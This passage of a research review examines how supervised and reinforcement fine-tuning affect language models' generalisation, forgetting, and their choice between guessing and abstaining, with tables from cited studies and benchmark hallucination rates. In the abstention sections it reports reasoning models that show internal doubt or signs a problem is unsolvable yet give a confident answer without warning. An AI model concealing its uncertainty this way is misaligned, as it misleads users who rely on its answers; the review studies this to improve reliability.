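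Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found out why this kind of collapse happens by testing models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and their success fell to zero when the test prompt replaced these with numbers. When the team kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old commands, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instructions because they were identical in every training example.

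The remedy was to vary the prompts. Lin and colleagues gave the four commands random new names in each training example, and success with numbered commands rose from 0% to 89%. They also tested larger grids and extra boxes, and trained some models on written reasoning as well as answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbered commands | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
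|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Reinforcement learning handled numbered commands far better than SFT on answers with a fixed prompt, as Chu and colleagues also found, but SFT on reasoning did better still. On the three harder kinds of puzzle, success fell by an average of 63 points with reinforcement learning and by 43 to 59 points with the four versions of SFT. SFT on reasoning with varied prompts did best on every test here. A puzzle counts as solved only if every box reaches a target within 30 moves, and this all-or-nothing scoring makes the drop on harder puzzles steeper.

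The comparison with reinforcement learning is less certain than the explanation of the collapse. A Llama model trained with the same reinforcement learning recipe reached only 43% on the original puzzles, so a better recipe might have generalised better. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests, which hides how far a model declines if training continues. The table also has no row for the base model.

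A chat model's SFT data contain a great variety of prompts, so its performance is unlikely to collapse on all unfamiliar inputs. But if some feature of the prompt never changes within one part of the data, performance on that kind of prompt could drop sharply when the feature does change.

### Why the training data and the stopping point matter

Later work weakens the general claim that SFT memorises. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved a lot in mathematics but little in coding or science, and it followed instructions less well. Many earlier studies stopped training around this point. With eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped and then rose above the base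 model's. Coding accuracy rose from 37.5% in the base model to 55.1%, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

Solution quality also mattered. Training on NuminaMath, a dataset with lower-quality solutions, lowered coding accuracy to 20.4% and science accuracy to 38.4%. Weaker base models gained little even from the good data and tended to copy the length of the solutions more than the method. Training too aggressively, with a high, constant learning rate over 16 passes, also lowered performance broadly. Ren and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with their base models, but each subject has its own test and difficulty, so the scores show how much the models improved in each subject, not how fast performance falls as inputs become less familiar. The training was also for reasoning rather than safety, and it made the models less resistant to harmful requests.

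Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, place part of the problem in the SFT loss itself. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = −(1/p) ∇p

The factor 1/p is large when the model assigns the token a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2. Training can therefore change the model most to fit the parts of a demonstration that it was least likely to produce. Wu and colleagues multiply the loss for each token by p, which cancels the factor, and report better results than standard SFT on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes an attempt to close the same gap in vision-language models by filtering the training data.

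### Forgetting is a different measurement

Another body of work measures how well models keep their earlier abilities after learning a new skill, not how they handle unfamiliar inputs, though researchers often cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning is more robust. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct a new skill in mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier ability, while those that reached the same level on the new skill through SFT lost much more of it.

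Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 60%, correct answer B with 30% and a wrong answer with 10%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong one and scale up the others, to 67% and 33%. SFT on demonstrations that all give answer B pushes B towards 100%. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.11 after reinforcement learning and about 1.2 after SFT.

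In their language-model experiments, a curve based on this kind of divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where models trained with SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. How far training moves a model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. But staying close does not guarantee better answers to unfamiliar prompts. When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty that keeps an RLHF model near its SFT version, its summaries generally got worse.

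Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in retaining skills also depends on what the model learns next. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a base model on mathematics with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, then gave both the same further training. After training on news summaries, the reinforcement learning version kept 95.0% of its mathematical accuracy and the SFT version kept 72.6%. After training on faulty mathematical solutions, both kept about 50%.

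"Robustness" in that paper means keeping a skill when the weights later change, and the mathematics tests stay the same throughout. Jiang and colleagues also edited the weights directly. They split each matrix of weight changes into separate directions, ranked the directions by size, and removed the largest one from every matrix. This left 81% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 95% of the gain from SFT, so the skill gained by reinforcement learning depended more on a few directions. The result could matter to someone who plans to fine-tune or compress a model, but it does not show how the unedited model responds to an unfamiliar question.

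### Comparisons with the base model

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on familiar and less familiar problems. Each model had 20 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, six of the eight base models listed beat their tuned versions when the prompt had no worked examples. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 51.7% of the questions, and the tuned version solved 44.9%.

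Whether tuned models decline faster depends on which test the decline is measured from. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 59.8% and the base model 52.6%. From Math-500 to MedCalc, the tuned model loses about 15 points and the base model about one. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model scored 90.8% without worked examples and the tuned model about 58%. From GSM8K to MedCalc, the base model loses about 39 points and the tuned model about 13.

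There are other reasons for caution. Munjal and colleagues forced each base model's 20 attempts to begin with different tokens, but drew the tuned model's attempts at random. Scoring the best of 20 attempts also favours a model with more varied answers. Switching the grading program shrank the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-14B on Math-500 from 10.8 points to 0.8. On MedCalc, the published scores for the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B are identical in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error. Munjal and colleagues also say that their results do not show which part of instruction tuning causes the differences.

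We found no published study that tests a base model and its fine-tuned versions on the same graded scale of unfamiliarity. Lin and colleagues used graded puzzles but did not test a base model, and Munjal and colleagues compared models without using a graded scale. Kang and colleagues did grade trivia questions by unfamiliarity, but they based the scale on the pretrained model's own error rate, so that model's accuracy has to fall steadily along it, however it would fall on an independent scale. For models with public training data, researchers could instead rank questions by how often the relevant fact appears in the pretraining text.

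## How wrong answers replace non-answers after fine-tuning

Accuracy scores do not distinguish between a false answer and no answer. In 2024, two research groups compared base models with fine-tuned models on this distinction. Both found that fine-tuned models gave more false answers, but neither result shows that safety training caused the increase.

### Three kinds of response from 32 models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience. The oldest were the GPT-3 base models of 2020, and the most capable was GPT-4. The questions came in five sets: addition of numbers with up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another city, multiple-choice science questions,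 and practical tasks such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order.

For most of the sets, the researchers ranked questions by a feature that makes them harder for people, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or the obscurity of a city. For science, they used human ratings of difficulty. They used a survey to convert each ranking to a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling one 16-letter word scores 97.

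Each model received every question in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by sources such as textbooks, exams and websites. A program classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses are those that don't answer the question, whatever the reason, so they include off-topic text.

Zhou and colleagues summarised the type of failure with a ratio:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

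This is the share of all failures that are false answers.

Fine-tuned models gave more correct answers than base models, but they also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned version of the largest. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

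As questions became harder, models gave fewer correct answers and more false ones. Ideally they would also have avoided more questions, but they did so only in a few weak cases, such as the latest GPT models on anagrams, and avoidance rarely rose faster than error. Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which a model was unlikely to give a false answer, whether because it always answered correctly or because it always declined.

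Fine-tuning seems to have removed non-answers, the visible kind of failure, at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 avoided hardly any easy questions, so its avoidance rate could not fall much further on hard ones. These results therefore don't show a sudden switch in the type of failure as questions get harder.

The scale measures how difficult questions are for people, which is not the same as how unfamiliar they are to a model. The questions about cities come closest to testing unfamiliarity, since the pretraining data presumably contains less text about obscure cities.

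### How much of the change is due to safety training

Nine of the fine-tuned models have a matching base model with the same size and pretraining. Six of these pairs are BLOOM models. Their fine-tuned versions, called BLOOMz, learned to follow instructions from a mixture of many tasks, and Zhou and colleagues list no safety training for them. False answers replaced non-answers in this family too, so instruction training can produce the change without safety training.

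Results for the GPT models suggest the same. Most of the fall in avoidance had happened by text-davinci-003, for which Zhou and colleagues list no safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first in the series with listed safety training and an output filter, avoided slightly more questions. Safety training may have added some refusals, but OpenAI also changed other things between these models.

The other three pairs are Llama 2 models and their chat versions, so comparing them shows the combined effect of helpfulness and safety training. None of the nine pairs isolates the effect of safety fine-tuning.

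### Whether unusable text protects the user

The main objection to this result is that the base models' avoidance was mostly not caution. Zhou and colleagues found that base models tended to produce text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A base model that responds to a sum with more sums is continuing the text, not judging the sum to be too hard, but the researchers scored this as avoidance.

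Two of their own findings support this objection. GPT-3 davinci and the base LLaMA models could often answer easy questions correctly, but only when the prompts were worded in certain ways. Some of their non-answers therefore came from a failure to treat the prompt as a question, not from a lack of knowledge. The rate of non-answers also did not correspond to question difficulty, so a user could infer little from a non-answer about whether the question was beyond the model.

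When fine-tuned models avoided a question, their responses were more likely to be some form of "I don't know." Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

Unusable text can still protect a user, because nobody acts on it. Whether that makes the base model safer depends on the cost of a false answer. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

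| Response | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 45 |
| No answer | 50 | 5 |
| False | 30 | 50 |
| False answers as a share of failures | 38% | 91% |
| False answers as a share of all answers given | 60% | 53% |

These invented figures show how the ratio can mislead. The fine-tuned model's failures are much more likely to be false answers, yet its answers are slightly more likely to be true. It gives 25 more correct answers and 20 more false ones. If the user believes every answer, the fine-tuned model is better if a false answer does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

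Users can reduce the harm if they spot the errors. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a model's response was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants frequently accepted false answers as correct, even on questions that people recognise as hard. The error rate was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

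### Steadier answers and scattered errors

A model fails abruptly when it answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, because the question has hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =".

To measure this, they took a correct response, picked one of the 15 wordings of the same question at random, and recorded how often the response to that wording was also correct. If a model gets a question right in 12 of the 15 wordings, the response to a randomly picked wording has an 80% chance of being correct. They did the same for responses that weren't correct and averaged the two results. A second version of the measure separates false answers from all other responses.

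Fine-tuned models were steadier across wordings on both measures. The improvement was large for the GPT family and smaller for LLaMA, though some questions at every level of difficulty still got different results when reworded. The improvement is evidence that fine-tuning does not make models switch between right and wrong answers more readily when the wording changes. As with avoidance, the comparison covers all of post-training, not safety fine-tuning alone.

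Steadiness has a drawback for users who check an answer by rewording the question, because they will catch fewer errors if a false answer to one wording usually means a false answer to the next.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely each model's successes followed a single cut-off, with every question below some difficulty answered correctly and every harder one missed. If success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, a higher score means a sharper drop at the curve's steepest point. Fine-tuned models scored lower than base models, so their correct answers followed human difficulty less closely. They solved some very hard problems but failed on some very easy ones.

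This is evidence against a sudden drop in accuracy, at least when questions are ordered by how hard humans find them. Part of the difference may be because base models fail on most questions, so their few successes are concentrated among the easiest ones.

Zhou and colleagues consider the lower score a bad result. Users could learn where to stop relying on a model if it succeeded on everything up to a known level of difficulty and failed on everything beyond it. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect. Errors scattered across difficulty levels make failure less abrupt, but they can be harder for users to predict.

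### Lists with more slots than true answers

In their main test, Ivgi and colleagues asked models for 25 answers to each of 95 list questions with fewer than 25 correct answers. When a model had to list 25 planets in the solar system, it began with the eight real ones. It then added Pluto, Ceres and three asteroids, and filled the remaining slots by repeating the asteroids and Ceres.

Most lists began with true answers, moved on to confabulations and ended in repetition. To test whether this pattern was due to chance, the researchers compared the order of each list with 1,000 random shufflings of the same items. The real order was far from random for all 14 base models in this analysis and for every dataset.

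In longer text, the model goes through an intermediate stage that the researchers call degenerate text, in which it rephrases earlier statements or varies a fixed pattern. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with mostly true statements, then gave her invented parents and brothers, restated her film credits in new words, and finally repeated whole passages.

Stronger models stay longer in the confabulation stage. Weak models soon start repeating themselves, which any reader can see. Stronger models produce more true facts, and when these run out, they invent more plausible ones before they start repeating themselves. Instruction tuning had the same effect, though it was much stronger in OLMo and Llama models than in Dolly, a version of the Pythia models with less fine-tuning. The chat version of Llama 3 70B was a partial exception, since it gave fewer false facts in total.

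Ivgi and colleagues also tried to get models to stop before making up items. They told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of these models then confabulated more. For base models, the researchers put three examples in the prompt, each a short list that ended when the true answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo models improved only slightly and still gave more than seven false items on average. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 often moved on to a new topic instead of filling the list.

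A base model can therefore learn to stop from a few examples in its prompt. The comparison with fine-tuned models isn't fair, though, because the base models got examples and the fine-tuned models got only an instruction.

### Whether the decline within a response is gradual

Ivgi and colleagues based their view that the shift is continuous on the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens in a text. Wikipedia passages typically score between 0.7 and 0.8. The ratio for the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and it fell more slowly for stronger models.

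This measure would fall gradually even if the model switched abruptly to repetition. Suppose a model writes 100 normal tokens, 75 of them different, and then repeats itself word for word. The score is 0.75 at the switch, 0.5 at 150 tokens and 0.375 at 200. The partly repetitive text is better evidence for a continuous decline, because it shows that models often pass through an intermediate stage. But that evidence only covers the decline from varied text to repetition. In the lists, each item is either true or false, and a model can switch from true items to invented ones between one item and the next.

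In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a more recent study of newer models, Chakrabarti (2026) fitted a curve to the rate of unsupported claims from the start to the end of long answers. On one set of factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate started at 63.0% and had a relative increase of 13.9% by the end. The largest model's rate started at 11.1% but had a relative increase of 152.8%.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but that conclusion relies on relative increases in error. The small model ends with an error rate of about 72% and the large one with about 28%, so the large model is still far more accurate. The result does show that the beginning of a large model's answer is a poor guide to the rest. A reader who checks the first few claims and finds them true may trust the later ones too much. The study compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't measure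 the effect of fine-tuning.

### Other causes of the same shift

Increasing a model's size or pretraining it for longer also replaces visible failures with false answers. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the requirement to list 25 items, so that a model could stop at any point, larger Pythia models repeated fewer items per list than small ones (9.7 compared with 16.4) but gave more false items (6.2 compared with 2.9). Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of size among base models, whose rate of incorrect answers rose considerably with the computation used in training.

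The visible breakdown of base models in these experiments also depends partly on how each token is chosen. In most of their tests, both groups always took the model's most probable next token, which encourages repetition. When Ivgi and colleagues sampled tokens from Pythia 12B more randomly, as chat products commonly do, the model repeated itself less but confabulated more and gave fewer correct facts.

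### Deliberate abstention

Zhou's measure counts every kind of non-answer, while *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures only deliberate ones. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A response counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

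Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, to separate the effects of each training stage. SFT and then DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The exception was questions that lack a key detail, like the one about the dog, where abstention dropped sharply during SFT. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered abstention.

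So post-training can increase deliberate abstention while reducing non-answers overall. The two results are compatible if most of a base model's non-answers are unusable text. They also come from different models and different questions, and Zhou's questions all had answers. Comparing the Tülu stages can distinguish the effects of different training methods, but not the effect of safety data from that of the other training data.

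Further training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that their developers had started from. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written working but still gave a definite answer, so a user who read only the answer got no warning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but their responses don't mention it.

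Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at about the same average rate. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. This prompt may have worked differently from the shorter instruction that Ivgi and colleagues used because it named specific situations.

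### Guessing in current models

All of these models are now old. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has more recent figures from AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of difficult factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. This is essentially the ratio that Zhou and colleagues used.

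When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy and noted that hallucination rates remained high. A year later, hallucination rates varied widely among leading models. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

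| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Guesses as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

These models are all heavily fine-tuned, so fine-tuning doesn't make guessing inevitable. The rate can also change quickly without much change in accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

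A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On a results page from around the same time, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The number of false answers users see also depends on accuracy. If a model answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives false answers to about 21% of all questions. With the same accuracy and a rate of 11%, it would give false answers to about 4%.

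Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The newer model does better on both OpenAI's test and AA-Omniscience, but OpenAI's rates are many times lower.

The reasons for the gap between developers are unknown because they haven't disclosed the training behind these results. Google may have rewarded abstention directly, or the low rates may be a side effect of something else. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's rise in the firm's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations, but doesn't explain how Google achieved this. Each rate is also an average over the whole benchmark, so it can't show whether guessing increases gradually or abruptly as the facts become more obscure.

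## Why a fine-tuned model guesses or says it does not know

When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model can guess or abstain. Developers have not explained why leading models differ so much in how often they guess, but smaller experiments show that the examples and rewards used in fine-tuning can make the same model guess more or abstain more. These experiments also give some idea of how abruptly a model switches from answering to abstaining.

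### The default response that fine-tuning teaches

Kang and colleagues trace guessing to a shortcut in training. If the base model already has the fact that a fine-tuning example asks for, training only has to link the question to it. If the base model lacks the fact, there is nothing to link to, and memorising such facts one at a time is hard. The model can still lower its average loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

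P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L( P, sᵢ )

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. P_unf is the model's best blind guess, meaning the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss if the model must use the same distribution for every unfamiliar question. Under SFT, it is the mix of target answers in those examples. If they all ask for birth years and supply the correct one, the blind guess is a plausible year, but if the target answer is always "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know" too.

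To test whether models fall back on this response, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and changed only the targets of the unfamiliar examples. One version spread these targets evenly over A, B, C and D, and the other split them evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. The test questions gave no reason to prefer B and C, so the preference came from the unfamiliar training examples.

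In the trivia experiment, a model learned to say "I don't know" more often as questions became more obscure. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were unrelated to how familiar the questions were, and the model did not learn to abstain more often on obscure questions. To teach a model to abstain selectively, developers therefore have to pair "I don't know" with questions that the particular base model cannot answer.

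The published curves bend gradually, but each point averages over many questions. If the model switched abruptly on each question, but at slightly different levels of familiarity, the averaged curve would still be smooth. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, where any sudden switch would have to occur.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried a related idea on ordinary instruction data. They split the answers in 3,468 conversations into separate claims, then asked the base version of Qwen3 4B five questions about each claim, with two attempts at each. If the base model could not recall a claim consistently, a second model removed it from the answer, or replaced the whole answer with an abstention if too little remained. About 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge survived. Becker and colleagues then asked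 the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people:

| Training data | Abstentions | True claims | True share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing unfamiliar claims made the models more accurate in both cases. The model in the second row improved while almost never abstaining. In the third row, accuracy rose further, but the model declined half the requests and gave half as many true facts. Most of the requests it declined were about people the ordinary model had made false claims about. All three models had the same base and prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the target answers. None of the differences between those answers involved safety data.

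### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models with two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, while the second gave 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

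2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and scores −1.75 on average. Abstaining scores −3 under the first scheme, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Under the second scheme, abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if the chance of being right is above 60%. Accordingly, as questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme guessed more often and those trained with the second abstained more often, on both multiple-choice and trivia questions.

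*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that common tests of language models also reward guessing. Like the rule-based checks used in some reinforcement learning, a typical test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but its instructions may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up information. Developers who use these scores to choose between models or training methods will tend to choose the ones that guess. The paper establishes that this incentive exists but does not measure how much of any model's guessing it causes.

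"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains where the plausible wrong answers come from. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The prediction assumes that the model's probabilities match how often statements are true, which pretraining encourages. A fine-tuned model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

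Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. The second scheme that Kang and colleagues used follows the same rule with a threshold of 60%, since its penalty is one and a half times its reward.

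In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model, which can also guess blindly. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were true. The models gave unfamiliar answers high scores if all the unfamiliar answers in training were true, and low scores if they were all false. High scores for unfamiliar claims reward a chat model for making things up, which is the risk that concerned the Llama 2 team.

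They compared the two kinds of reward model on longer answers. One learned from GPT-3.5's answers, many of them on topics unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B. The other learned from Llama's own answers, which were mostly false on unfamiliar topics, and this made the reward model cautious about unfamiliar claims. After SFT alone, 47% of the facts in the chat model's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the cautious one. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward gave a vaguer but mostly correct answer, writing only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

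### The best policy has a sharp threshold

Any reward of this kind produces a threshold. If a correct answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, answering is better than abstaining when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

The best policy is to answer every question above this level and none below it. With Kang's second scheme, the results look like this:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward for answering | False answers if the model always guesses | False answers if it switches at 60% |
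|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | +0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 61% | +0.05 | 39% | 39% |
| 59% | −0.05 | 41% | 0% |
| 30% | −1.5 | 70% | 0% |
| 10% | −2.5 | 90% | 0% |

The question barely changes between the third and fourth rows, but the model goes from always answering to never answering, and its rate of correct answers drops from 61% to zero. This is an abrupt failure as measured by accuracy and type of response. But the reader now gets a clear warning and no false answers. The model that always guesses declines smoothly, yet it does more harm on every question below the threshold. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that a model fails safely, and good training can cause a sudden drop in accuracy.

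Putting the switch in slightly the wrong place also lowers the score only a little, because answering and abstaining are worth almost the same near the threshold. A model that switches at 55% instead of 60% loses at most 0.25 points on any question. Real models will not switch so sharply, because they have only a rough internal estimate of whether they are right, and the KL penalty in RLHF keeps them near their earlier behaviour.

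The threshold prevents more harm when the reward suits the model's use. With a 60% threshold, up to 39% of the model's answers to the hardest questions it still attempts are false. A single reward sets the same threshold for harmless and dangerous errors, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold.

### Why training can collapse into constant abstention

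A reward that favours the right policy does not guarantee that training will find it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a number between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, try to maximise the expected reward

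p(success) + c · p(fallback)

Arora and colleagues first tried this with a small network that moved through mazes. Reaching the goal within 50 steps counted as success, and walking to a nearby safe square counted as a fallback. The network initially succeeded about 20% of the time. With c at 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. With c at 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 up, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time and never reached the goal again.

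The collapse has two steps. At first, the network earns about 0.2 on average from heading for the goal and, say, 0.4 from falling back, so training favours the fallback. Falling back is the right choice for such a weak network, but it ends the practice that would have improved it. Then the training signal fades, because, as Arora and colleagues prove, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all outcomes other than the dominant one. A network that falls back 99.9% of the time will make no attempt at the goal in about 94% of batches of 64 tries, and those batches provide no training signal.

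Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) · log p(success) + c · log( 1 − p(error) )

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective strongly penalises a model that never succeeds. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time. If it doubles its successes to 2% by falling back less, the expected reward rises by only 0.006, but the new objective rises by about 0.42, so training still pushes the model to try.

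GracefulRL also replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual change in how often the model attempts a question. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q. Under the formula, the best policy is to attempt the question every time if q is at least c, and otherwise a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c at 0.8, the model should attempt a question with a 50% chance of success 40% of the time, and a nearly hopeless one about 20% of the time. The drawback is that the model sometimes guesses on hopeless questions. A language model can do better than this simple case because it can work on a problem before deciding whether to commit to an answer.

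The method reduces but does not remove the risk of collapse. In the maze, GracefulRL also ended in constant fallback when c was 0.8 and the network made only 16 or 32 tries per update. With 64, it still had some success. Ordinary training can also collapse in the other direction. When Arora and colleagues kept adjusting the fallback reward to match the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter language model, the model's abstention rate rose to about 30% and then suddenly dropped below 0.5%.

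### How trained abstention performs on new problems

In their main language-model experiment, Arora and colleagues trained base versions of Qwen3 on mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with one of five sentences, ranging from encouragement to attempt everything to advice to avoid guessing, and each sentence had its own value of c. On AIME, a hard competition for American school students, the 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly 79.1% of the time when encouraged to attempt everything and 8.9% when advised to avoid guessing. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the model abstained at least 73% of the time when advised to avoid guessing.

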